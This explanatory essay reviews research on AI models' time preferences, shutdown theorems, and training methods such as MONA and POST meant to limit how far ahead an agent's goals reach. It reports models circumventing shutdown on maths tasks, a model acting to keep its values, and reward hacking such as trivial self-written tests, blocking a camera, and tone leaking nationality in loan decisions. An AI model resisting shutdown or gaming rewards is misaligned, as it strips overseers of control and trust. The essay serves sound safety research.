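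Mazeika and colleagues also asked 23 models to choose between pairs of possible states of the world, drawn from a list of 500. The largest models' preferences formed a cycle (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A) in fewer than 1% of the triples tested. Their answers therefore come fairly close to fitting a single utility function, but this doesn't show that the function would stay fixed over time.

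### How patient are the models?

In a much more detailed study, *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) began with the Kirby questionnaire, which asks 27 questions such as whether one would prefer $31 today or $85 in seven days. The answers give an estimate of k, the measure of impatience in the hyperbolic formula, where a reward loses half its value after 1/k days.

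| Who answered | k | Delay that halves a reward's value |
|---|---|---|
| Heroin patients | 0.025 | 40 days |
| People who don't use drugs | 0.013 | 77 days |
| Qwen3-4B, playing a heroin patient | 0.0041 | 244 days |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 400 days |
| Qwen3-8B, Gemini and Claude | 0.0016 | 625 days |

The two Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, are small, with four and eight billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Rios-Sialer and colleagues report that the models' discount rates are 3 to 8 times lower than people's. The factor of 3 seems to come from comparing a model playing a heroin patient with people who don't use drugs. If each role is compared with the matching group of people, the models' rates are 5 to 10 times lower.

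A second method gave nearly the opposite result. For each question, Rios-Sialer and colleagues varied the later payment, up to 20 times the immediate one, to find the amount at which the model switched from "now" to "later". Qwen3-4B had a switching point on 26 of the 27 questions. The average k implied by these points was 0.076, about six times the human figure, and the median was 0.018, slightly above the human figure. Across eight conditions with the two Qwen models, the average k ranged from 0.039 to 0.226.

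The comparison with people is less fair here because the human figures come from the ordinary questionnaire. The averages also leave out any question where the model never switched. But both methods involve the same kind of trade, so a model with a stable degree of patience should not look five times more patient than people on one and six times less patient on the other.

The models' written reasoning makes a stable preference look even less likely. When Qwen3-4B had to explain its choice before answering, it took $31 today over $85 in a week, citing possible inflation as one reason. It still took the $31 when the later payment was $620. In the role of a heroin patient, it chose $47 today over $924 in 160 days, then chose to wait when the offer rose to $925, although both explanations favored taking the money now. Qwen3-8B, in the same role, chose $54 in 117 days over $54 immediately, reasoning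 that waiting might help with impulse control.

### How easily does the answer change?

Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, tested whether instructions could make models more or less patient. They gave 12 models eight choices between 20 cents in four weeks and an amount that varied by question, paid in one week. Each model had to name the first question on which it would wait for the later payment, which gave a discount factor between 0.62 and 0.95. The prompt sometimes told the model to be future-oriented and sometimes to be present-oriented.

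The largest possible difference between the two instructions was therefore 0.33. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3 mini, which both reason before answering, came close to it. Both also became more patient when told to act as a finance minister and less patient in an imagined disaster. GPT-4o discounted more steeply when told to think of the future, the opposite of the intended effect. Mazyaki and colleagues conclude that such models misunderstand the instruction, but a model could produce the same result by confusing which end of the list was the patient one.

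Even recent models change their answers a good deal under pressure. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports the results of giving the Kirby questionnaire to seven models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus, 30 times in each condition. Without pressure, their median k was between 0.0003 and 0.006, again well below the human figure.

| Change to the prompt | Effect on k |
|---|---|
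| A stressful scenario that doesn't mention pressure | × 1.4 |
| Wording that puts the model under pressure, in a new conversation | × 2.8 |
| The same wording as a follow-up, after the model has already answered | × 12.6 |

The first effect disappeared when the researchers removed sets of answers that had the same letter for every question. The second came mostly from four of the seven models, while GPT-5.6, Kimi and Claude Sonnet did not change. The third is large enough to move a model's k from 0.001 to about the human level. It may partly reflect something other than impatience, since a model asked the same questions again in new wording may take this as a hint that its first answers were wrong.

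Roles can matter even more than pressure. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) turned the marshmallow test into a game for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. At each simulated minute, the model could eat and score 1 point, or wait. It scored 2 points if it lasted the full 20 minutes.

In 19,200 runs, the model waited to the end without eating 76% of the time. But in any given minute, its odds of eating were 66 times as high when it played a child as when it played an adult. When Manakina and colleagues removed both the ages and the instructions about how much the character liked sweets, nearly every run lasted to the end, so the impatience in this game came mostly from the characters. Making the model deliberate more, by having it question itself before each decision, raised its odds of eating by 42%.

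One small model's answers don't look like discounting at all. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, varied both the delay and the premium, which is the percentage by which the later payment exceeds the earlier one. They then fitted the probability that a model would wait:

P(wait) = σ(b₀ + b₁ × delay + b₂ × premium)

Here σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Someone who discounts the future should have a negative b₁ and a positive b₂, and so should want a larger premium for a longer delay. Qwen3-4B's choices implied a smaller premium for a longer delay. For example, if a model with this pattern were indifferent between $100 now and $120 in a month, it might accept $110 in a year instead of the $100. The larger Qwen3-8B showed the normal pattern, though it discounted short delays only weakly.

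Tak and colleagues also found that models satisfied the four conditions of expected utility theory more often when they reasoned before answering. Qwen3-4B gave its odd answers about delay with reasoning switched on. These findings are compatible, because a consistent agent may even value a later dollar above an earlier one. Training a model to be more rational in this sense may therefore not give it a sensible attitude to time.

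### Choosing a payment that comes too late

Rios-Sialer and colleagues told 30 models to act for a household choosing between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum ($100,000, $300,000 or $500,000) in ten years. Most prompts also gave a deadline and told the model to choose the option with the greatest benefit within that time, so they had a correct answer however patient the model was. With a deadline of one, two or five years, only the $20,000 could arrive in time. Each model answered 960 prompts, which varied the deadline, the later sum, the order and labels of the options, and the description of the situation.

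The table shows how often four of the models chose the ten-year payment. The first model is a later version of Qwen3-4B that never writes out its reasoning before it answers.

| Deadline | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Qwen3-4B | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 47% | 55% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 years | 50% | 82% | 0% | 1% |
| 5 years | 53% | 92% | 0% | 3% |
| 10 years | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
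| 50 years | 100% | 100% | 97% | 82% |

The figures of 47–53% come almost entirely from the order of the options, rather than from uncertainty. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues swapped the two payments, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 kept its answer in at most 6% of cases with these deadlines, because it usually chose whichever payment came first. The size of the later payment made almost no difference. Qwen3-4B made a different mistake. It chose the ten-year payment more often as the deadline moved from one year to five, although the money would still have come too late.

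Several of the most advanced models in the test, including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and o3, chose correctly in 95–100% of cases with deadlines of one to five years. Rios-Sialer and colleagues think that the Claude models used a rule of thumb, choosing the early payment whenever the deadline was under ten years. Their evidence is that the smaller Claude models began to choose based on the order in which the options were listed when the deadline was 20 or 50 years.

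Claude Opus 4.7 did not, and its results fit reasoning about the dates just as well as they fit a rule of thumb. The later payment arrives after ten years, so a model that checked which payments could arrive in time would also switch at ten years. An experiment could separate the two explanations by moving the later payment to year seven and setting a deadline of eight years. A model using the rule of thumb would then take the early payment, while a model comparing the dates would take the later one.

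Passing this test also shows little about how much weight a model gives the future. A model that gave the future no weight could still read the deadline and pick the payment that met it. The prompts without a deadline come closer to testing preference. On these, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 chose the ten-year payment 96% of the time, Claude Opus 4.7 94% and GPT-5.4 88%. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose it 62% of the time overall, but 100% of the time when it came second and 23% when it came first.

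Even a model that consistently chooses the later payment may be comparing returns rather than showing patience. Getting $100,000 in ten years instead of $20,000 in six months is a return of about 18% a year. A good financial adviser would recommend it to any household that could afford to wait, however impatient the adviser was personally. GPT-5.4 chose the $100,000 in 62.5% of cases and always chose to wait when the later payment was $300,000 or more, roughly as one would expect if it were comparing returns.

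### Finding the preference inside a small model

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also looked for the part of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 that produces its choices between short-term and long-term options. The model processes text in 36 layers, each passing a long list of numbers to the next. The researchers trained a simple classifier on these numbers to tell short-term options from long-term ones. It worked best at layer 26, where it correctly classified 99.2% of examples not used in training.

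This shows that the information is present at that layer, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, the researchers took pairs of prompts that led to different choices. They recorded one component's numbers while the model processed the first prompt, then put them into the same component while the model processed the second. If the model's choice moved towards the first answer, that component had helped to cause the choice. Across 71 pairs, the largest effects came from components in layers 21, 24, 31 and 35.

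In these layers, time horizons from seconds to centuries formed groups roughly in order of length. At the point where the user's message ends and the model's answer begins, only a split between short-term and long-term remained. This may help explain how a model can represent the difference between two years and ten and still choose a payment that arrives too late.

To shift the preference, Rios-Sialer and colleagues added a fixed list of numbers, v, to the output h of a layer while the model was working:

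h → h + αv

They took v from a classifier trained on pairs of options such as "Firefighting and troubleshooting" and "Culture-building and capability development", which contrast short-term with long-term thinking without mentioning time. A positive α pushed the model towards the long-term option and a negative α towards the short-term one. The best setting, at layer 22 with α = 50, multiplied the odds of the long-term answer by about 3.4, which would raise a probability of 50% to 77%. Adding v at layer 26, where the classifier detected the preference most accurately, had much less effect.

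The change also showed in longer answers. One question was what a team should focus on when facing a major challenge. The model's answer was about resilience and shared purpose when it was pushed towards the long term, and about immediate communication and deadlines when it was pushed towards the short term. Another language model rated 13 such answers on a scale from −10 to 10. At α = 50 in layers 19 to 22, pushing towards the long term raised the average rating by 2 to 3 points, and pushing towards the short term lowered it by 3 to 6. At α = 60, the text became incoherent.

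These results show that researchers can change how a small model talks and how it chooses between such options, but not clearly that the researchers had found its time preference. A model that had only learned the vocabulary of strategic planning would also score higher on both tests, and no humans checked the ratings. The search narrowed the preference down only to layers 17 to 35, about half of the model, and those layers also carry information about whether a chain of reasoning contains errors.

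It is also unclear how well the method would work on larger systems. The researchers repeated the swapping experiment on nine Qwen models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In the smallest, replacing the output of one attention component (a part that moves information between words) could restore about 90% of the difference between the two answers. In models with four billion parameters or more, it restored at most 30%. The figures for the smallest models are unreliable, but the preference seems to be spread across more components in larger ones.

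### Does hypothetical money reveal a real preference?

Unlike a person, a model choosing between $31 today and $85 in seven days receives no money and doesn't have to live through the week. Even in Manakina and colleagues' game, the model could tell that a minute had passed only from the prompt, and by waiting it gave up only the points it could have taken earlier. The answers may therefore reflect the model's prediction of what a sensible person would say, or of what the user wants to hear.

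*Why wait?* (2026), a comparison of theories of waiting in biology, economics and machine learning, notes that people's measured discount rates also predict their behaviour outside the laboratory only weakly. But the same preference can be observed in a person's everyday life, whereas the closest equivalent for a language model is its behaviour on long tasks, where an early shortcut can cause trouble later.

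Hypothetical answers can still matter if people act on them. A model that recommends the ten-year investment to a million households will affect their savings whether or not it has preferences of its own. The dependence on wording and order is then a practical fault, because two households with the same needs could get opposite advice.

Poor planning can also make a model's actions look impatient. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes to estimate planning and impatience separately. Its model of decision-making includes a discount factor and allows for decisions in which the agent looks only one step ahead. Suppose an agent takes 10 points now instead of waiting three steps for 30. It may have a discount factor below about 0.69, or it may never have considered the later reward. Raising the later reward to 300 would help distinguish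 these explanations, because an agent with a discount factor of 0.6 would then wait, while one that looked only one step ahead would still take the 10.

There is some evidence that models can consider later consequences when they act. Researchers have found that a model may take an action now that it would otherwise avoid, to keep its values later.

### Long tasks and long horizons

How long a task an AI system can complete is separate from how far ahead it cares about outcomes. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures task length by how long a skilled person would take to do the same work. In "Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models" (May 2026), it reports that the task length at which an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeds half the time is at least 16 hours. METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring anything longer.

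This figure, which METR calls a time horizon, measures ability. A system could do 16 hours' worth of work on a report due tonight and give no weight to anything that happens tomorrow. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 showed the opposite combination. It nearly always chose the ten-year payment when there was no deadline, but couldn't reliably work out which of two payments would arrive within two years.

The discount factor used in training doesn't determine how far ahead a system cares. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, developers mostly choose this number for computational convenience, according to *Why wait?*. It sets an effective horizon in steps, but a step may be a single word or command, so the factor doesn't translate into a number of days. A system trained this way could still learn to recommend long-term choices, such as saving for a pension.

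In practice, how long a system can work on a task limits how far it can act on any concern for later outcomes. A system that loses track of its work after an hour can do little about the next decade, however much weight it gives to outcomes that far off. As systems become able to carry out longer tasks, any such concern will have more effect on what they do.

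## Can an AI's goals be limited in time, and at what cost?

An agent that cares about next year's results usually has a reason to make sure it is still running then. If its developers might switch it off sooner, it may give up some time, money or present output to make that less likely. It would have much less reason to do so if it cared only about today's results. Patience can therefore make an agent harder to control, and researchers have proposed several ways to limit how far ahead an AI's goals extend.

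Suppose a shutdown n steps from now would cost an agent g units of utility, and the agent can lower the probability of that shutdown by q if it gives up c units now. With a discount factor of δ per step, it gives them up if

c < q × g × δⁿ

The table shows the most the agent would give up when q is 0.1 and n is 10. In the middle column, the loss is fixed at 100 units. In the last column, the agent would earn 1 unit per step forever if it kept running, so a more patient agent also has more to lose.

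| Discount factor (δ) | Limit if the loss is 100 | Limit if the loss is 1 per step forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.0002 |
| 0.9 | 3.5 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 1 | 10 | no limit |

Raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the limit by 2.6 in the first case and by 26 in the second.

### Thornley's three theorems

*The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) asks how to design an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. It proves three theorems about why this is hard.

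According to the First Theorem, an agent that can influence the button without giving anything up will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will try to cause a pressing if it prefers what it expects to happen after one. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent thinks at least one step ahead, that it would rather have a higher chance of getting what it prefers, and that it doesn't mind tampering with the button as such.

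This result doesn't apply to an agent with no preference about the button, but the Second Theorem shows that a useful agent will rarely be indifferent. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short life or a long one. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer in lives of equal length. If its preferences are complete and transitive, and don't depend on what other options it has, it can be indifferent between the short life and the long one in at most six of the 36 possible pairs. For example, if it is indifferent between 3 facts in a short life and 2 in a long one, it must prefer 3 facts in a long life to 3 in a short one.

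The Third Theorem brings in cost and time. It describes each possible life as a list of utilities, one per step, so that (6, 2, shutdown) is a life in which the agent gets 6, then 2, and then shuts down. It has four conditions:

1. How the agent ranks two options doesn't depend on which other options it has.
2. It is indifferent between two lives that have the same utility at every step and end at the same step.
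3. Its preferences are complete.
4. Its preferences are transitive.

The agent must also have some patience. In at least one case, it would give up some utility early for a large enough gain later, and would refuse an early gain of the same size if the later loss were large enough.

The proof compares a life in which the agent keeps running with one that is the same until somebody presses the shutdown button. Because its preferences are complete, the agent prefers the first, prefers the second, or is indifferent. If it prefers to keep running, it likes a third life better still, in which it gives up some early utility for a larger gain later. By transitivity, it prefers the third life to the one that ends in shutdown, so it would accept the early loss to avoid the shutdown and get the later gain. If it prefers to shut down, the same reasoning shows that it would accept an early loss to cause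 the shutdown. If it is indifferent, both results follow. The more patient the agent is, the larger the early loss it will accept for a given later gain.

In Thornley's example, the fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first. It is indifferent between shutting down at the second step and running through that step without finding anything. So it would give up the 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering the 101. An exponential discounter does this if its discount factor is above about 0.495, and an agent that doesn't discount would give up 100 facts for the 101.

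The theorem is about what an agent prefers, so it doesn't show that the agent can make such a trade. An agent that can't reach the button or doesn't know it exists will do nothing about it, however patient the agent is. But a more capable agent will probably find more ways to influence whether people switch it off.

Thornley doubts that developers can solve the problem by removing patience altogether. A step lasts only as long as one action, so an agent that looked no further than the next step would appear to be "flailing wildly". He also doubts that they can rely on training an agent to dislike tampering with the button. The agent might learn to avoid only the tampering methods it encountered in training, and then build a decoy button or talk people out of pressing the real one. A patient agent would have more reason to look for methods its training didn't cover.

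Other results about shutdown also depend on patience. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar describe new situations in which most of the goals an agent could have learned in training would lead it to avoid shutdown. Their proof works only if the discount factor is high enough.

### Would such an agent cause a catastrophe?

David Thorstad argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that these theorems are too weak to support fears of an existential catastrophe, because an agent might prefer to keep running in general and still stop when people tell it that it is about to cause a disaster. He compares such an agent to his dog, which likes to eat disgusting things but drops them when told to.

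A request to shut down gives the agent new information, because people who urgently want it to stop probably have a reason. Suppose the agent then thinks there is a 10% chance that continuing would cause a disaster worth −10,000, and otherwise expects to gain 100. Its expected loss from shutting down is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 10,000 = −910, so it would gain by stopping. Thorstad directs this objection at the First Theorem, but it also shows that patience can make an agent try harder to be shut down, just as it can make an agent try harder to keep running, depending on its goals. With the q and n used in the table above, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 would give up as much as 82 units to make its own shutdown more likely, while one with a factor of 0.9 would give up at most 32.

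This helps only if the agent cares about the disaster. A machine that values only paperclips has no reason to stop if the disaster would harm people but leave its factories running. Thorstad replies that developers may well fail to build an agent that always does what people want, but that this is very different from building one so indifferent to people that it ignores an urgent warning. An agent might also value respecting people's wishes for its own sake, which would give it a reason not to tamper with the button after a request. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) turns a similar idea into a formal requirement that, when the person wants the machine off, the machine must always prefer some alternative to blocking the shutdown.

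Thorstad objects to Krakovna and Kramar's result because it assumes that all the goals that fit an agent's training are equally likely. On that assumption, an agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes is at least as likely to steal an albino snake as to leave it alone. Current systems generalise much better than that, though not perfectly.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) finds a different gap in an argument by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Turner and colleagues show that agents which maximise their average reward, and so give every step equal weight, tend to avoid shutdown because it closes off their other options. But an agent that avoids shutdown will try to disempower humanity only if it thinks it must do so to stay on, and they give no extended argument that it would think this.

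The experimental evidence is mixed. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* reports a test in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the shutdown in 88–95% of runs. When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when they said that shutdown took priority over every other instruction. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how the models should shut down.

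These models date from 2025, and nobody would have been harmed if they had kept working on maths. The results are therefore weak evidence of how a more capable system would behave when much more was at stake. They suggest that the models were mostly trying to finish the task, which is a short-term goal, so limiting how far ahead the models cared might not have stopped them.

Thorstad's objections weaken the argument for catastrophe but not the narrower conclusion, since an agent that wastes resources on staying switched on is a problem even if nobody dies. He adds that the remedies make agents perform worse, which he calls a safety tax. Whether a remedy is worth using therefore depends on how much of the problem it removes and how much useful work it prevents.

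### A steep discount or a fixed end date

The most direct remedy is to make the agent impatient. In the table, a discount factor of 0.5 reduces the most it would give up to resist shutdown from 9 units to 0.01. But a large enough loss from shutdown restores the motive to resist. An agent with a factor of 0.5 would give up as much as one with a factor of 0.9 if it stood to lose about 36,000 units instead of 100. Steep discounting also has little effect when shutdown is only one step away. With the loss fixed at 100, the agent would then give up at most 5 units at a factor of 0.5 and 9.9 at 0.99.

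Even a mild discount can discourage long work. *IterResearch* (2025) describes an AI research agent trained with a discount factor of 0.995 per step. The third step of a run that reached the right answer in 5 steps earned 7.8% more than the third step of one that reached it in 20. Discounting shortened the agent's runs by 5.7% on average. *ProCredit* (2026) calls this effect a "length tax" and reports that discounting shortened runs on easy, medium and hard tasks. With a discount factor of 0.95, a final reward that comes 20 steps later counts 36% as much.

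Penalizing extra steps helps when they waste time, but hurts when the agent needs them to check its work. These experiments were about efficiency, and didn't test whether the agents became easier to switch off. Steeply discounting future rewards during training also may not make the finished system impatient.

A goal with a fixed end date gives no weight to anything that happens after that date, rather than just less weight. A machine that cares only about paperclips made by Friday has no reason to spend this week building factories that open next year. But until Friday it can be as patient as any other agent. If it doesn't discount at all before the deadline, it would give up as much as 10 units on Monday to raise its chance of keeping 100 units on Thursday by 10 percentage points. The deadline limits how long the machine has a motive to resist shutdown, but not how strongly it resists before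 then.

The deadline also gives the machine a reason to sacrifice the future for the present. On Friday evening it would run up any debt or wreck any equipment to make one more paperclip, because the consequences would come on Saturday. An agent with a short horizon may be just as dangerous as a patient one if it can do lasting damage quickly.

The machine may not stop on Friday either. Suppose it assigns a one-in-a-million chance that its clock is fast and the deadline hasn't yet passed. Once the clock shows Saturday, its actions can further its goal only if the clock is wrong, so it may keep making paperclips. Developers would need something outside the machine's goals to switch it off on time.

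An agent with a one-week horizon has no motive of its own to plant an orchard or run a ten-year drug trial. People could divide such a project into weekly goals and judge each week's work by how well it served the whole project. The agent would then work on long-term projects without caring about their eventual results, but only as well as people could plan them.

### Rewarding the next step and judging the long run

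*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) turns this division of labour into a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The method is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which an AI system earns a high reward in a way its developers didn't want. The paper focuses on hacks that take several steps, because a system may find a long plan that no human understands well enough to judge.

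In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the action with the highest sum of present and later rewards:

r(now) + γ × r(next step) + γ² × r(step after) + …

Here γ is the discount factor. MONA replaces everything after the first term with an overseer's judgement:

r(now) + approval(now)

The overseer's approval is an estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can then learn a long plan if each step looks sensible to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that such training gives the agent an incentive to influence its present state and rewards, but not later ones.

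They tested the method in three settings. In the first, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned a reward for tests that were correct, whether or not they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, it learned to write very easy tests and then code that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, it earned less reward, but its code did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

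In the second, the model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the rewritten applications still left out nationality, but their tone hinted at it. For example, the model described an English applicant's finances more harshly than a Welsh applicant's, although the figures were identical. The model trained with MONA didn't use nationality and did about as well as possible without it.

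The third was a grid in which an agent earned 1 point for pushing a block into a hole and lost 0.01 points per step. A camera ended the game when it detected a block going in. The agent could cheat by blocking the camera's view with one block and then pushing both blocks into the hole. If the honest route took 10 steps, it would earn 0.90 points, while a 25-step trick would earn 1.75. Agents that optimised over many steps learned the trick, but the one trained with MONA did not. However, when the researchers made the approval less accurate, an agent needed to look several steps ahead to do the task well. Developers may therefore have to choose a horizon long enough for the task but too short for the trick.

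The method stops working if approval depends on actual results. In a variant of the loan experiment, approval depended on the decision a fixed copy of the model made from the rewritten application. The model being trained learned to sway that copy through its tone, and nationality influenced the decisions again.

MONA also can't prevent a hack that takes only one step. The programming model could still write code that just lists the answers its tests expect, and it still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the step it is taking. MONA avoids creating a motive to plan for later rewards, but a model that picks up lasting aims in another part of its training may pursue them anyway.

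Using MONA means giving up long-range work whose merit people can't recognise in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move that the program AlphaGo made against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Experts first thought it was a blunder and later called it brilliant, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar's team advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, because developers could still catch most reward hacking by monitoring.

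Under MONA, the overseer rather than the agent decides how to weigh the present against the future. If the overseer thinks that almost everything should go to the far future, training will reward the agent for each step that sacrifices the present.

### Preferences only between lives of the same length

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes keeping an agent's concern for the long run and removing only its interest in how long it runs. POST stands for Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, where a trajectory is the agent's whole life up to shutdown. A POST agent might prefer ten paperclips to five if it shuts down at the same step in both cases. If it shuts down at different steps, it has no preference, however many paperclips there are in either case.

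Such an agent has incomplete preferences, like the machine whose two subagents disagreed, so the Second and Third Theorems don't apply to it. Thornley defines a lack of preference between two options as choosing between them at random.

An agent rarely knows when it will shut down, so each of its options could lead to lives of several lengths. Thornley shows that POST and some further conditions imply a rule he calls Neutrality+. Under this rule, the agent maximises expected utility but ignores how its choice affects the probability of each length, as if it were certain that it couldn't change its chance of shutting down at any given moment.

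In the table's example, the agent's life is either short or long. The agent that follows Neutrality+ treats both lengths as equally likely, whatever it does.

| Option | Paperclips in a short life | Paperclips in a long life | True chance of a long life | Ordinary expected utility | Utility under Neutrality+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 10 | 100 | 50% | 55 | 55 |
| Resist shutdown | 8 | 98 | 90% | 89 | 53 |
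| Invest in a factory | 5 | 150 | 50% | 77.5 | 77.5 |

An ordinary maximiser resists shutdown. The agent that follows Neutrality+ would never resist in this case, because resisting would leave it with two fewer paperclips whether its life is short or long. But it still invests in the factory, giving up five paperclips in a short life for fifty more in a long one. POST therefore removes the agent's motive to give up paperclips for a longer life, but the agent will still sacrifice the present for the future.

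If resisting shutdown took no effort, the agent would have no reason not to resist and might do so by chance. It could also harm people who stood in its way, such as someone who owned the land it wanted for a factory. It would usually have little reason to hide what it was doing, since hiding takes effort and it wouldn't make an effort to avoid the shutdown that would probably follow. But people would still have to notice in time to stop it.

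One worry is that an agent with incomplete preferences would complete them to protect itself from money pumps. Thornley answers that the agent can avoid exploitation by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers think it is irrational to let past plans affect present preferences, but developers only need the agent to be able to do so.

To train such agents, researchers give them less reward for repeatedly choosing lives of the same length, and prevent them from remembering which lengths they chose before. The best an agent can do is to vary the length at random. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes how Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) applied this method to agents that collected coins on a grid and could press a button to make the game longer. They scored each agent's neutrality by

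−Σ P(length) × log₂ P(length)

When there are two possible lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1, one that chooses the longer game 90% of the time scores 0.47, and one that always chooses it scores 0. A second score, usefulness, compared the coins an agent collected with the most it could have collected in a game of that length. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both scores, which shows that the method can work in a very simple game. Cullen and colleagues also studied this kind of random choice in language models.

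Thorstad objects to this measure of usefulness. Suppose the short game has one coin in reach and the long game has 100. A neutral agent plays each game half the time, so it collects 50.5 coins on average, while an ordinary agent always extends the game and collects 100. Yet both get a perfect usefulness score. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from the ordinary sense of usefulness.

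How much this matters depends on who controls how long the agent runs. If people decide, the agent can use whatever time they give it and little is lost. More is lost when the agent has to keep itself running. For example, if running out of power counts as a shutdown, a POST robot has no reason to interrupt its work to recharge.

### Goals that are soon met

An agent also has less reason to resist shutdown if it has little left to achieve. Suppose a machine wants 100 paperclips and gains nothing from any more. Once it has them, it has no use for more metal, even if it is perfectly patient. This works only if the machine can fully meet its goal, because a bounded utility function that only approaches its limit always leaves something to gain.

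Uncertainty makes it harder to limit the machine's goal. If success is worth 100 and the machine is 99.9% sure it has counted correctly, removing the remaining doubt is worth 0.1. The machine has no other use for its resources, so it might spend all of them on recounting and guarding its paperclips, even for such a small gain. A small penalty for each day it keeps running would give it a reason to stop. Developers could instead let it treat 99% confidence as good enough, but it would then have no preference among the many plans that reach 99%, and some of these might be harmful.

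An agent's goal can be to shut down. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes earlier work by Martin and colleagues on an agent that voluntarily goes to a shutdown state. For example, if every step of running is worth −1 to an agent and being off is worth 0, its best plan is to stop immediately. Such an agent won't sacrifice anything for the far future, but Thornley thinks it is unlikely to be very useful.

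Developers could require the agent to finish a task before they let it stop. This would give it a motive to work, but also a motive to get switched off sooner by other means, such as frightening people into pressing the button. This is the other half of the Third Theorem, in which an agent makes sacrifices to cause a shutdown instead of preventing one. The more patient the agent is, the more it will sacrifice to avoid a long run of −1s.

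Easily satisfied goals suit tasks with a clear end, such as booking a flight or proving a particular theorem. They work less well for aims such as reducing disease, because there is always more to do. People could give the machine one limited goal after another, but whoever chose each new goal would have to decide how much of the present to give up for the future.

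## Which of a person's preferences should an AI serve?

Even if a superintelligence had a single set of preferences, each person it served might have conflicting ones. Suppose Nora decides on Monday to diet and tells her AI assistant not to order her any cake. On Friday she asks it for a slice. If the AI infers what she wants from both requests, it may end up with the mixture of short-term and long-term desires that a commenter on *Rationality versus Short Term Selves* warned about. It might learn from Friday's request to order cake and from Monday's not to let her eat it, and so buy a slice every week and throw it away, which she wouldn't want on either day.

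### Wanting what one would want

According to one well-known proposal, an AI should serve the preferences that people would have under better conditions. In the first example in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A friend who knows this and gives him box A does what Fred asked but doesn't help him. Yudkowsky calls the choice Fred would have made with better information his "volition", and working out that choice "extrapolation".

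Under the full proposal, a superintelligence would start from the volition of humankind. It would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and had matured together for longer. It would then act where the resulting wishes strongly agreed.

Knowing more could favour either of Nora's preferences. If her diet has no effect on her health, learning this would favour the cake. Thinking for longer probably favours the diet, because a craving passes while the reasons for dieting remain.

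The condition about being the people we wish we were favours long-term preferences most clearly. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to kill Steve because he hates him, though he says that Steve is a danger to others. Fred also wishes he were free of hatred. Extrapolation removes the hatred and, with it, the decision to kill. If Nora wishes she didn't crave cake, the same step removes the craving.

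People probably wish they didn't have their cravings more often than they wish they didn't have their long-term plans, so idealising a person's preferences will usually favour the long-term ones. But this isn't true by definition. Someone who counts every calorie might wish they could enjoy a birthday party, and idealising their preferences would then give the diet less weight.

It is harder to decide when the AI should ask people what they want. Yudkowsky wants people's own wishes to decide which of their desires the extrapolation includes. Nora might leave out the craving if the AI consulted her on Monday, and the diet if it consulted her on Friday. Yudkowsky uses "muddle" to describe cases where people would be dissatisfied whatever they got, and he gives their muddled preferences less influence. That makes the AI more cautious about Nora's case but doesn't determine which of her preferences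 it should serve.

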